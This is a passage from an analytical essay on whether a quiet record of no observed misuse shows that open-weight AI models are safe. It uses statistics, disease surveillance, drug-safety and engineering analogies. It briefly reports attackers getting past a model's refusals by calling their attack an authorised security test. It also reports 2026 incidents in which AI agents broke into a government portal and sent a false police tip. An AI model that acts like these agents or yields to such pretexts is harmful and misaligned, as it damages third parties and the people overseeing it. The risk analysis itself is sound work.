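The 0.4% and 1.25% estimates come from the same survey and bear directly on open weights. The experts considered a world in which AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus in a laboratory, and their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they assumed two safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders, and the most capable AI models would need closed weights and protection against attempts to get around their refusals. It would take several centuries without an epidemic to confirm from the epidemic record alone that these measures had helped, if governments adopted them, or that they had been unnecessary, if governments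 did not.

The estimates of 0.15% and 1.0% are from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which models attacks by a single person. It concludes that the annual risk might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI let an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. That increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. So a rise in risk can be far too small to detect from decades of experience and still be large enough to justify considerable expense.

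The last pair shows how much informed people disagree. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts, which asked for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including outbreaks from laboratory accidents as well as attacks. A quarter of participants put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of at least 200, and a decade without such an outbreak would hardly narrow the gap.

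The higher estimates may still be wrong. The experts in the first survey were poor at predicting when AI would match the virologists, and they may be no better at predicting epidemics. But the fact that no such epidemic has happened yet does not show that they are too pessimistic.

### Why prior beliefs dominate

The calculation of the upper bound of three a year leaves out everything people knew before the record began. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge by starting with a "prior", a judgement of how plausible each possible rate is, and adjusting it to the data. With zero events, the result depends heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show why in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, again using the contrast agent.

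One can think of a prior as imaginary patients. Suppose a doctor's opinion is worth as much as having seen $a$ reactions among $N$ patients. After $n$ real patients without a reaction, the doctor's estimate of the risk is

$a / (N + n)$

The real patients appear only in the denominator. The numerator comes entirely from the prior, because the data contain no reactions at all.

Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor initially expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. This opinion carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients with 0.042 reactions among them. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor's estimate falls to 0.022%, a seventh of the initial figure. The doctor is now 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%.

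A doctor who is more confident in the same starting estimate of 0.15% could give it as much weight as data from 5,000 patients. The same 167 patients would then lower the estimate only to 0.145%. This is almost seven times the first doctor's estimate, even though both doctors followed the rules correctly.

Starting with no opinion does not avoid the problem, because statisticians have several priors meant to express this, and they give different bounds when there are zero events. One treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and for the contrast agent it gives nearly the same bound as the rule of three. Others put more weight on the extremes, which can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. These priors also give a 50% chance that the agent harms more than half of all patients, which no doctor would believe. Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should state their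 real opinions and defend them.

A period without misuse may also increase disagreement for a while. Suppose two people both expect a model to lead to one serious attack a year. The first is guessing, and their prior carries as much weight as observing half an attack in half a year. The second has studied similar models closely, and their prior carries as much weight as observing ten attacks in ten years. After two years without an attack, the first expects 0.2 attacks a year and the second expects 0.83. Their estimates now differ by a factor of about four, although they have seen the same record and neither has made an error. To find out why they differ, one would have to ask each of them where their prior came from.

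A cautious-looking upper bound can also lead to the wrong decision. Smith, one of the three researchers, had a newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, up to 0.023% of healthy babies might test positive by mistake. Only about one baby in 250,000 has the disorder Casey tested positive for, so with that error rate, the chance that she had it was 1.8%. But after consulting medical experts, the researchers' best estimate of the error rate was one in 14,000. That made the chance 5.3%, so using the upper bound had understated Casey's risk almost threefold.

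Overestimating the risk from existing AI models can make it easier to approve a new one. Suppose existing models actually lead to 0.1 attacks a year, and a new one would raise the total to two. After a year without attacks, a cautious analyst might use the upper bound for existing models, three attacks a year, as the baseline. The new model would then seem to add no risk, because the total with it is still below the baseline.

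Because the prior matters so much, direct evidence about it can be more useful than waiting. Parry and colleagues give an example. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use language models from mid-2025, some without biological safeguards. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The median forecaster had expected 27% with language models and 12% without.

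When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the 0.3% had been based on a record of one outbreak in 333 years, lowering it to 0.2% would have taken another 167 years without an outbreak. The trial took two months. But its percentages correspond to only about four and five people, too few to rule out that the models doubled the success rate, and newer models may help more. The forecasters also saw one another's estimates before giving their final ones. Still, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, and only nine raised them. If a repeat of the trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

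### The same limit in engineering

Engineers met this problem decades ago with software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft control software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

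Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, but on only 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

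Faster testing helps only when a system rarely receives inputs in normal use. If it receives one input a day, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3. Similarly, a developer can send an AI model thousands of dangerous questions in an afternoon, many more than real attackers might send in a year. That is a good way to find out what the model will answer, but it cannot speed up the rest of an attack, because growing a pathogen takes as long in a test as it does in real life.

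Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If all failure rates are treated as equally plausible at the start, and a system then runs for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again is only about 50%. A year without an event would therefore give even odds of another. This is far too pessimistic for epidemics, because people have good reason to start with a low rate, but very little of their confidence then comes from the year without an event.

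Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

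Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly covered the shorter distance. It had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. However, RAND's 275 million miles is a minimum and applies only to a record with no deaths.

Waymo's city-level figures show how much the meaning of a zero can vary. By the end of March 2026, its cars had been in no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. Waymo's safety site lists a 100% reduction compared with human drivers for each city. The last three columns below are calculated from the mileage and human crash rates on that site.

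| City | Miles without a driver | Human rate, serious crashes per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.15 | 7.8 | 0.04% | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.17 | 2.7 | 7% | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.23 | 1.2 | 29% | 0.56 |

In Los Angeles, the record is excellent evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than people do. In Atlanta, human drivers would also have had no serious crashes more than a quarter of the time. Waymo's announcement (2026) reports that human drivers would be expected to have 1.2 such crashes in Atlanta, and it claims statistical significance there only for airbag deployments and injuries of any severity, which are more common.

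Waymo can make these comparisons because it knows how far its cars have driven, must report injury crashes to a federal agency, and can look up how often human drivers crash on similar streets. People who judge an open-weight model by its lack of observed misuse usually have no equivalent information. Without an expected number of incidents, they cannot tell whether their zero is like the one in Los Angeles or the one in Atlanta.

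In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher objects that RAND's way of putting the question ignores everything about a car except its mileage. No company would put a car on the road without extensive precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The objection is fair for models too, since a year without observed misuse can add a little to whatever confidence thorough tests before release have already given.

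## Whether misuse would be seen, and how soon

The rule of three assumes that someone notices every event, and does so immediately. Misuse of an open-weight model is unlikely to meet either condition. Vets have a method to correct for missed cases, because a country that wants strict import rules may have to show it is free of a disease when its only evidence is that nobody has found a case. Late reports need a separate correction.

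### Showing that a disease is absent

The vets' method comes from *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007). It remains the reference method, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. Applying it to misuse requires two probabilities. The first, $q$, is the probability that misuse of a certain kind is going on, judged before looking at the record. The second, $S$, is the probability that observers would detect at least one case if such misuse were going on.

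A record can be quiet for two reasons. There may be no misuse, which has a probability of $1-q$. Or there may be some and observers have missed all of it, which has a probability of $q(1-S)$. These add up to $1-qS$, so the probability that there is no misuse, given a quiet record, is

$P(\text{none} \mid \text{quiet}) = (1-q)/(1-qS)$

Suppose someone is initially 50% confident that a model has not been misused. If observers had only a 10% chance of detecting misuse, a period without observed misuse raises that confidence to 53%. If they had a 90% chance, the confidence rises to 91%.

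$S$ depends on how many events there would be and how well each one is hidden. The table again starts from 50% and shows the probability of no misuse, given a quiet record, if each event has the same independent chance of detection.

| Events, if misuse is happening | Observers detect 1% of events | Observers detect 10% | Observers detect 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 67% |
| 10 | 53% | 74% | 99.9% |
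| 100 | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This supports the view that a period without observed misuse is reassuring, at least about common misuse. If a hundred criminals are using a model and observers have a one in ten chance of catching each, the chance that all hundred stay hidden is tiny. But a hundred attacks by one disciplined group are not independent. If the group never makes a mistake, observers may find none of them, and the top row is a better guide than the bottom one. Martin and colleagues' method includes ways to allow for this dependence.

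To estimate $S$, vets draw a "scenario tree" of every step needed to detect the disease. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, did this for a fox tapeworm that can kill people but had never been found in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. An infected pig would be detected only if a meat inspector noticed small lesions in its liver (a chance of about 10%), then sent a sample to a laboratory (20%), and the laboratory recognised the parasite (40%). The chance of all three happening is less than 1%.

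Swedish inspectors examined 88,009 pigs over ten years, about 30 times the number of foxes that Sweden tested. But the foxes provided most of the evidence, because the pig inspections had less than a 1% chance per year of finding the parasite. Few pigs would have caught it, and inspectors would have missed nearly all of those that did.

To take invented numbers, victims of AI misuse might notice the harm half the time. Investigators might realise that the attacker used AI in 20% of those cases and identify the model in 30% of that group, and somebody might publish the result half the time. Only 1.5% of misuse would then be publicly linked to the model, even though no single step has a rate below 20%. A very large number of downloads without a reported crime may therefore be weak evidence, as 88,009 healthy-looking pigs were.

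### The tapeworm that turned up

Wahlström and colleagues assumed that if the parasite were in Sweden, about 1% of foxes would carry it. They started from even odds that Sweden was free of it, and ten years of negative tests raised that probability to 99% by December 2009. The first infected Swedish fox was shot in December 2010, before the paper came out in February 2011.

*Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* reports that a later national survey found the parasite in three of 2,985 foxes, or about 0.1%. That is a tenth of the level in the model, and it makes a big difference to $S$. Sweden had been testing about 300 foxes a year. If the test catches four in five infected animals, testing 300 foxes has a 91% chance of detecting a parasite that infects 1% of them, but only a 21% chance if it infects 0.1%.

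Wahlström and colleagues had seen this weakness. When they reran the model with 0.05% of foxes infected, the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite dropped from 99% to 54%. They also mentioned that the parasite might already be present at a level lower than they had assumed. The 99% could still have been right despite the discovery, since their inputs imply about a 14% chance each year that the parasite would arrive and establish itself, and it could have done so in 2010. But the survey found infected foxes in three separate regions, so the parasite had probably been in Sweden for longer.

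Anyone who says people would have noticed misuse by now is also assuming how much of it there would be. $S$ will seem high if they picture hundreds of hackers, but it could be close to zero if the real misuser is one careful group with a laboratory. In that case, the lack of observed misuse would be almost no evidence that none had occurred.

The tapeworm model also suits AI because each year, before adding the new test results, it raises the probability of infection to allow for the chance that the parasite has arrived since the last count. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some group starts misusing a model, and that once a group starts, it carries on. If observers have a 50% chance per year of detecting ongoing misuse, confidence that there is none rises from 50% to 89% over ten quiet years and then levels off. If they have only a 10% chance, confidence is 53% after the first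 quiet year and 36% after the tenth. It falls because each later quiet year raises confidence by less than the chance of new misuse lowers it.

### How much goes unreported

Drug researchers have measured how much harm official records miss more carefully than most people have. Doctors are supposed to report suspected side effects to a regulator, but usually nobody forces them to. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

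If the same were true of misuse, observers would learn of 6% of events, and a year without a reported case would rule out only rates above 50 events a year, instead of rates above three. Across the middle half of the studies, that limit would range from 17 to 150 events a year.

Doctors leave most adverse drug reactions unreported, even serious ones. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. The worst example is toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Reporting rates can be much higher, though. The same review cites an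 Australian hospital where staff had reported the severe skin reactions of 71.6% of 81 patients.

These percentages don't transfer directly to AI. A doctor has no reason to hide a side effect and usually knows which drugs the patient took, whereas a hacker hides on purpose and the victim seldom knows which model was involved. But security firms and journalists compete to be the first to report a new kind of AI attack, while doctors get little recognition for reporting a rash. A regulator can also learn of a side effect even when 94% of cases go unreported. If there are 50 cases and each has a 6% chance of being reported, the regulator will hear of at least one about 95% of the time.

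The larger difference is that the drug researchers could calculate the 94%, because they had a full count of reactions to compare with the reports. Nobody has a full count of AI misuse, so every detection probability for it, including those in this section's examples, is a guess.

### Who would notice

Nobody keeps central logs of how people use an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues point out that identifying marks in its output are unreliable, because someone who runs the model privately can skip the step that adds them. Casper and colleagues add that a series of people in several countries often modify an open-weight model and pass it on. Even an investigator who recovers the model from a criminal's computer may have trouble working out who is accountable for it.

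An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 shows that serious misuse can become public and still be missing from any model's misuse record. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how the attackers combined two open-source agent frameworks and ran up to eight AI agents over four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream analysed the attack but could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI intrusion without naming a source.

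The model may have been open or closed. The attackers got past its safeguards by calling the attack an authorised security test, which they would not have needed to do with a version that no longer refused anything. Given the evidence, someone counting attacks traced to a named open-weight model would rightly leave this one out, so the count would stay at zero even if the model's weights were public.

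Victims and police have their own reasons for keeping quiet. People who fall for a fraud are often ashamed of it. A company that has lost data may fear lawsuits, and may tell only the people it has to. Police usually don't publish details of an investigation before a trial, and if the suspect pleads guilty to a simple charge, nobody may ever explain in court what software was on the laptop. (The laptop can also help. Someone who avoided a company's logs by running a model at home may still have the model, and perhaps the conversations, on a disk that police can seize.)

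Much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies whose models were misused. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of hackers and fraudsters they have caught, but each can see only its own platform. Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. Since most of the leading open-weight models come from China, the public record for those models lacks the kind of cases that closed-model companies report.

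Differences in detection rates make comparisons between open and closed models unreliable. For example, if there were 100 attacks with closed models and companies caught and reported half of them, the public record would contain 50. If there were 500 attacks with open-weight models and outsiders traced 2% of them, it would contain only ten. Closed models would appear to be used in five times as many attacks as open-weight models, when they were actually used in one-fifth as many.

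Official reporting rules may not reveal misuse that would otherwise go unseen. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, both of which mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights has to be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But a developer who sees a model help someone with a biological weapon may have no way of knowing whether an attack followed.

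Such rules also tend to apply to incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues cite the sexual images that people made with the AI model Grok without the subjects' consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak. One image scores as a moderate harm, and only the total is severe. The rules also miss failed plots, which are among the most informative events for judging how many people want to misuse a model. Even Gomez and colleagues' own criteria, which are broader than the law, put an alleged plot involving the poison ricin among the incidents that needed no international response.

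### False alarms

Misuse can also be overstated, because people sometimes blame AI for attacks in which it did little. Security firms that sell protection against AI attacks gain from making them sound common, and the AI Incident Database accepts allegations of harm as well as proven cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) is a useful check on such claims. This annual report from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, draws on more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025. Mandiant saw malware that queried language models during attacks. But Kutscher writes that it does not regard 2025 as a year when breaches "were the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful break-ins still came from ordinary human and system failures.

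This evidence comes from people who examined many break-ins closely, and it counts against a large hidden wave of AI-driven hacking in 2025. It is weaker evidence about how much AI helped attackers prepare, since fake emails and attack code seldom show whether AI helped write them. It also predates the more capable open-weight models of 2026.

The tapeworm formula assumes that there are no false alarms, because a laboratory can retest any suspicious sample. False alarms about AI are harder to clear up, but they don't change how much a quiet record lowers the probability of misuse. If one year in ten produces a false alarm regardless of whether there is real misuse, a quiet year becomes 10% less likely in both cases and the ratio between them stays the same. False alarms do make a reported case weaker evidence of misuse. If the probability of real misuse starts at 50%, $S$ is 50%, and false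 alarms occur in one year out of ten, a reported case raises that probability to about 85% rather than to certainty.

Analysts who want to exclude false alarms have to raise their standard of proof. They might count only cases in which logs or seized files show which model was used. That would remove many real cases along with the doubtful ones, so fewer cases would be recorded even if misuse were just as common. A shortage of cases that meet such a strict standard is therefore not strong evidence that misuse is rare.

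### What delay does to a quiet year

Before misuse of a released model appears in the news, someone has to plan and carry out an attack, someone else has to notice it, and someone has to publish a report. If there are no reports today, attacks may already have happened that are still unnoticed or unpublished.

Epidemiologists tracking an outbreak correct for late reports by dividing the number of cases reported so far by the share they expect to have received. If 60% of cases normally reach them within a month, and 30 have arrived in that time, the true number is probably about 50. This doesn't work when no misuse has been observed, because zero divided by 0.6 is still zero, so the correction has to apply to the exposure instead.

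Suppose that misuse happens at a steady rate and that every case eventually becomes public, after an average delay of one year. Suppose also that a hidden case's chance of surfacing in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been hidden. The chance that a case from $t$ years ago has surfaced by now is then $1-e^{-t}$, which is 60% for a case from eleven months ago and 8% for one from a month ago. The average over the whole year is 37%, so a year without observed misuse provides only as much evidence as 0.37 years would if reporting were instant.

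The upper bound on the rate is therefore 3/0.37, or about eight events a year, instead of three. If only a quarter of events ever surface, it is about 33. In general, a quiet period of $T$ years with an average delay of $\mu$ years has an effective exposure of

$T - \mu(1-e^{-T/\mu})$

| Quiet period | Effective exposure, with an average delay of one year | Upper bound per year with no delay | Upper bound with the delay | Upper bound if only a quarter of events ever surface |
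|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.11 years | 6 | 28 | 113 |
| 1 year | 0.37 years | 3 | 8 | 33 |
| 2 years | 1.14 years | 1.5 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 5 years | 4.01 years | 0.6 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 10 years | 9.00 years | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.3 |

Reporting delay affects short records most. It makes the bound almost five times as high after six months but hardly changes it after ten years. Events that never surface multiply the bound by four in every row. Waiting longer therefore reduces the effect of slow reporting, but not the effect of misuse that stays hidden for good.

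The time an attacker needs to prepare also shortens the exposure. If nobody can mount a certain attack within six months of getting the model, it could have happened only in the last six months of the first year after release. With the same average reporting delay, the bound is 28 a year, as in the top row.

The assumption that some cases surface quickly matters here. If every case took exactly one year to become public, the effective exposure after a year without observed misuse would be zero, and the record would provide no evidence about misuse.

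The average delay is hard to choose because the well-known cases are the ones that surfaced quickly. If the true average is one year and an analyst looks at the misuse discovered during a model's first year, no delay in that sample can be longer than a year, and the sample average would be about three and a half months. Using that figure in the formula would give a bound of about 4.2 events a year when it should be eight. The lags of zero to nine months for image models and malware have the same bias.

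### How long discovery has taken

In Mandiant's figures for 2025, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. The delay depends heavily on what the attacker wants, because a criminal seeking a ransom has to announce the attack sooner or later, while a spy benefits from staying hidden.

Under the same assumptions as before, a year without observed misuse would give an upper bound of 3.2 for break-ins with a median delay of 14 days and 5.2 for those with a median of 122 days. Both bounds are too low because Mandiant can only measure intrusions that somebody discovered, and it measures the delay only until the victim finds out, which may be long before the public does.

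If an attack is discovered late, the evidence may also be gone. Kutscher mentions BRICKSTORM, a tool for maintaining secret access to a network, which attackers have kept in place for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. By the time they find the intruder, they no longer have the records of how the attack began, which may have held the only sign that the attacker used an AI model. Some operations last much longer. According to Lee, a Chinese contractor group ran a scanning platform for state hackers from May 2018 until June 2026, and the US authorities seized its internet domains that August.

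Drug safety problems take even longer to detect, although nobody is trying to avoid detection. Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that 32% of them later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent warning on the label or a public announcement. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

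The formula from animal health can be used to estimate how much four years without an observed problem should raise confidence in one of these drugs. Before any experience with the drug, the chance that it would never have such a problem was 68%. Half of the drugs that did have a problem had shown no sign of it after 4.2 years, so $S$ at that point was 50%. For a drug with no observed problem by then, the chance that it would never have one had risen to 81%. A doctor who took those four years as proof would therefore have been wrong about almost one drug in five.

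Problems can surface faster when regulators approve drugs on earlier evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 cancer drugs that went through the FDA's accelerated route between 2011 and 2020 received at least one safety action, a category that also includes milder warnings. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

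Acting on a problem takes longer than seeing it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that at least one country had withdrawn. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first published report of the reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. For nearly a third of them, the first report took at least five years. A quick first report did not lead to a quicker withdrawal. Withdrawn drugs are not typical of all drugs, but the dangerous cases are the ones that matter here.

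All these drug delays run from launch, and people also count from launch when they say a model has been out for two years without trouble. The delays include the time it took for harm to occur, so they shouldn't be used as pure reporting delays in the exposure formula.

### Two biological attacks that nobody recognised

In September and October 1984, a salmonella outbreak made 751 people ill in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*, by Török, Tauxe and colleagues, describes how investigators traced most of the cases to salad bars at ten restaurants. The investigators could not find a supplier, food or water source that the restaurants had in common, and they did not conclude that the contamination was deliberate. About a year later, a criminal investigation found that members of a religious commune had contaminated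 the salad bars. The commune's laboratory held a matching strain of the bacteria.

Doctors noticed this outbreak almost immediately but missed its cause. The same could happen after an attack that a model had helped with. Even if investigators identified the attackers, they would still have to find out where the attackers had got their advice.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters in 1993, two years before its sarin attack on the subway. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs the incident. On July 1, neighbours made 118 complaints about a foul smell and saw mist coming from a cooling tower. Officials took air samples, collected some of the dark fluid running down the building, and refrigerated it. They found no obvious danger to health. Nobody tested the fluid for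 microbes, and within weeks the cult had cleared out its equipment.

The incident was largely forgotten until the subway attack led police to investigate the cult. The public learned the truth in May 1996, almost three years after the spraying. The sample stayed in storage until November 1999, when a laboratory in Arizona received it and found a strain of anthrax that vets use to vaccinate animals. The strain was nearly harmless, and its concentration in the liquid was at most about a hundred-thousandth of what a weapon would need. Researchers telephoned 39 clinics and hospital departments in the area and found no sign that anyone had caught the disease.

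At the start of 1995, a count of anthrax attacks in Tokyo would have been zero, although a group with money, a laboratory and a wish to start a world war had already tried one. The attempt stayed hidden because it failed. If the strain had been deadly and the sprayer had worked, Takahashi and colleagues would not have needed a telephone survey to look for victims. Observers are therefore much more likely to learn of a successful biological attack than of a failed one, and a record without successful attacks can't show how many people are trying.

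In both cases, police work revealed the crime after health officials had missed it. This is some reassurance about large conspiracies, whose members can confess, but less about a single person with a downloaded model, who has no accomplices.

### Late disclosure with complete logs

Several incidents in 2026 show that reports can come late even when a company has complete records. These were unintended actions by closed models, not misuse, but they still test how quickly incidents are reported. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false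 tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

By contrast, Hugging Face published its account of the July intrusion within a week of the agents' first actions, because its own monitoring had caught them. Disclosure in the Australian and Philadelphia cases depended on the developers checking their logs and then telling the people affected. If someone misused a downloaded model, the first report would have to come from a victim, the police or the misuser.

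## Whether past quiet carries over to the next model

Even if observers noticed every misuse of a model immediately, the record would describe only the past, and people mostly want it for decisions about the future. The rule of three doesn't account for this difference because it assumes a constant rate of misuse. Engineers who certify safety equipment sometimes also assume a constant rate, but only under strict conditions.

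### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic equipment that prevents accidents, such as a controller that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Manufacturers normally have to follow its procedures throughout the design. It also has an alternative route, "proven in use", for devices that weren't designed this way but have worked for years without trouble.

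Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reprints the conditions for relying on a device's earlier use. The earlier use must be the same as the planned use, or close enough to it. If the two differ in any way, analysis and testing must show that hidden design faults are still unlikely enough. The failure data must be adequate, and the assessment must allow for how new and complex the device is and how bad a failure would be. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) adds that the user needs a record of the hours in use, a list of firmware versions, and a formal system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones.

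The device also needs a long operating record. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* applies the rule of three to the second of the standard's four safety levels, where the target of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours requires 30 million hours without a failure. A single device would take about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 devices would take about four months. The article warns that the hours can mislead, since users don't report every failure and some of the devices shipped may be spares in storage. Download counts can mislead in the same way, since some copies of a model may never be run.

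Small changes can require new evidence. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, publishes rules for software in nuclear plants that cover even a new version of the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Engineers must then retest the affected software unless they can show that the instructions are identical. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that after a software update, a self-driving car's earlier miles may no longer indicate how safe it is.

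An open-weight model's record of no observed misuse would not meet most of these conditions. Nobody logs the hours of use, counts the failed attacks or knows whether next year's users will resemble last year's. But it meets one condition unusually well, because published weights never change. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the constant-rate assumption as "a frozen system in an unchanging environment", and an old open-weight model fits only the first part of that description because its environment keeps changing.

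People build new tools around old weights. The security firms Vidoc and Aisle, for example, matched some of Claude Mythos's results by using new software to coordinate older open-weight models. Attackers also learn from one another and share modified models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that some techniques for making a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge fail after someone fine-tunes it on fewer than 100 examples. Defences change too, which may lower the rate of misuse. The next model will differ in its weights as well.

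### When the rate is rising

After two years without observed misuse, the upper bound on a constant rate is 3/2, or 1.5 events a year. The same bound applies to the coming year. Now suppose that the rate has been doubling every six months. If it is currently $r$ events a year, it was $r/2$ six months ago and only $r/16$ two years ago. The expected number of events over the two years is

$r(1-1/16)/\ln 4 \approx 0.68r$

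Setting this equal to 3, as the rule of three does, gives a current rate of at most 4.4 events a year. If the doubling continues, the expected number in the coming year is $3r/\ln 4$, or at most about 9.6. This limit is more than six times what it would be if the rate were constant.

| How the rate changes | Highest rate now, per year | Highest expected number of events next year |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.7 | 0.5 |
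| Stays constant | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doubles every year | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Doubles every six months | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Doubles every three months | 8.4 | 45 |

Waiting longer hardly lowers the bound if the rate of misuse is growing. Ten quiet years would lower the bound on a constant rate from 1.5 to 0.3 events a year. If the rate doubles every six months, they would lower the bound on the current rate only from 4.4 to 4.2, and waiting even longer would not lower it further. The early years add almost nothing because misuse would have been very rare then anyway.

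The record cannot show which row of the table is right, because a count of zero contains no trend. An estimate of the growth rate has to come from other evidence, such as tests of what models can do.

### What safe operation can promise

Some researchers seek a weaker result than a bound on the rate. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) consider a company that wants to expand a fleet of self-driving cars. They calculate how confident the company can be that the cars will have no accidents for a limited further period.

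Before the cars start driving, the company has to judge how likely it is that they will never cause an accident of the relevant kind. It does not have to estimate how dangerous they are if that is wrong, because Bishop and colleagues assume whichever accident rate makes the prediction worst. That rate is a moderate one, since very dangerous cars would have crashed already and nearly safe ones are unlikely to crash soon.

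Suppose a regulator is 72% sure at release that nobody will ever use a model for a certain kind of attack, and two years pass without one. In the worst case, the rate that makes an attack in the third year most likely given two quiet years, a dangerous model would be used for about 0.46 attacks a year. A model with that rate would have a 40% chance of two quiet years, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 28% to about 13%. A dangerous model would have a 37% chance of an attack in the third year. Multiplying 13% by 37% gives about 5%, so the regulator can be at least 95% confident of a third quiet year.

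The table converts the researchers' figures to the case of a model with two quiet years behind it. It assumes constant use.

| Further quiet period, with 95% confidence | Confidence needed at release that this misuse will never happen |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% |
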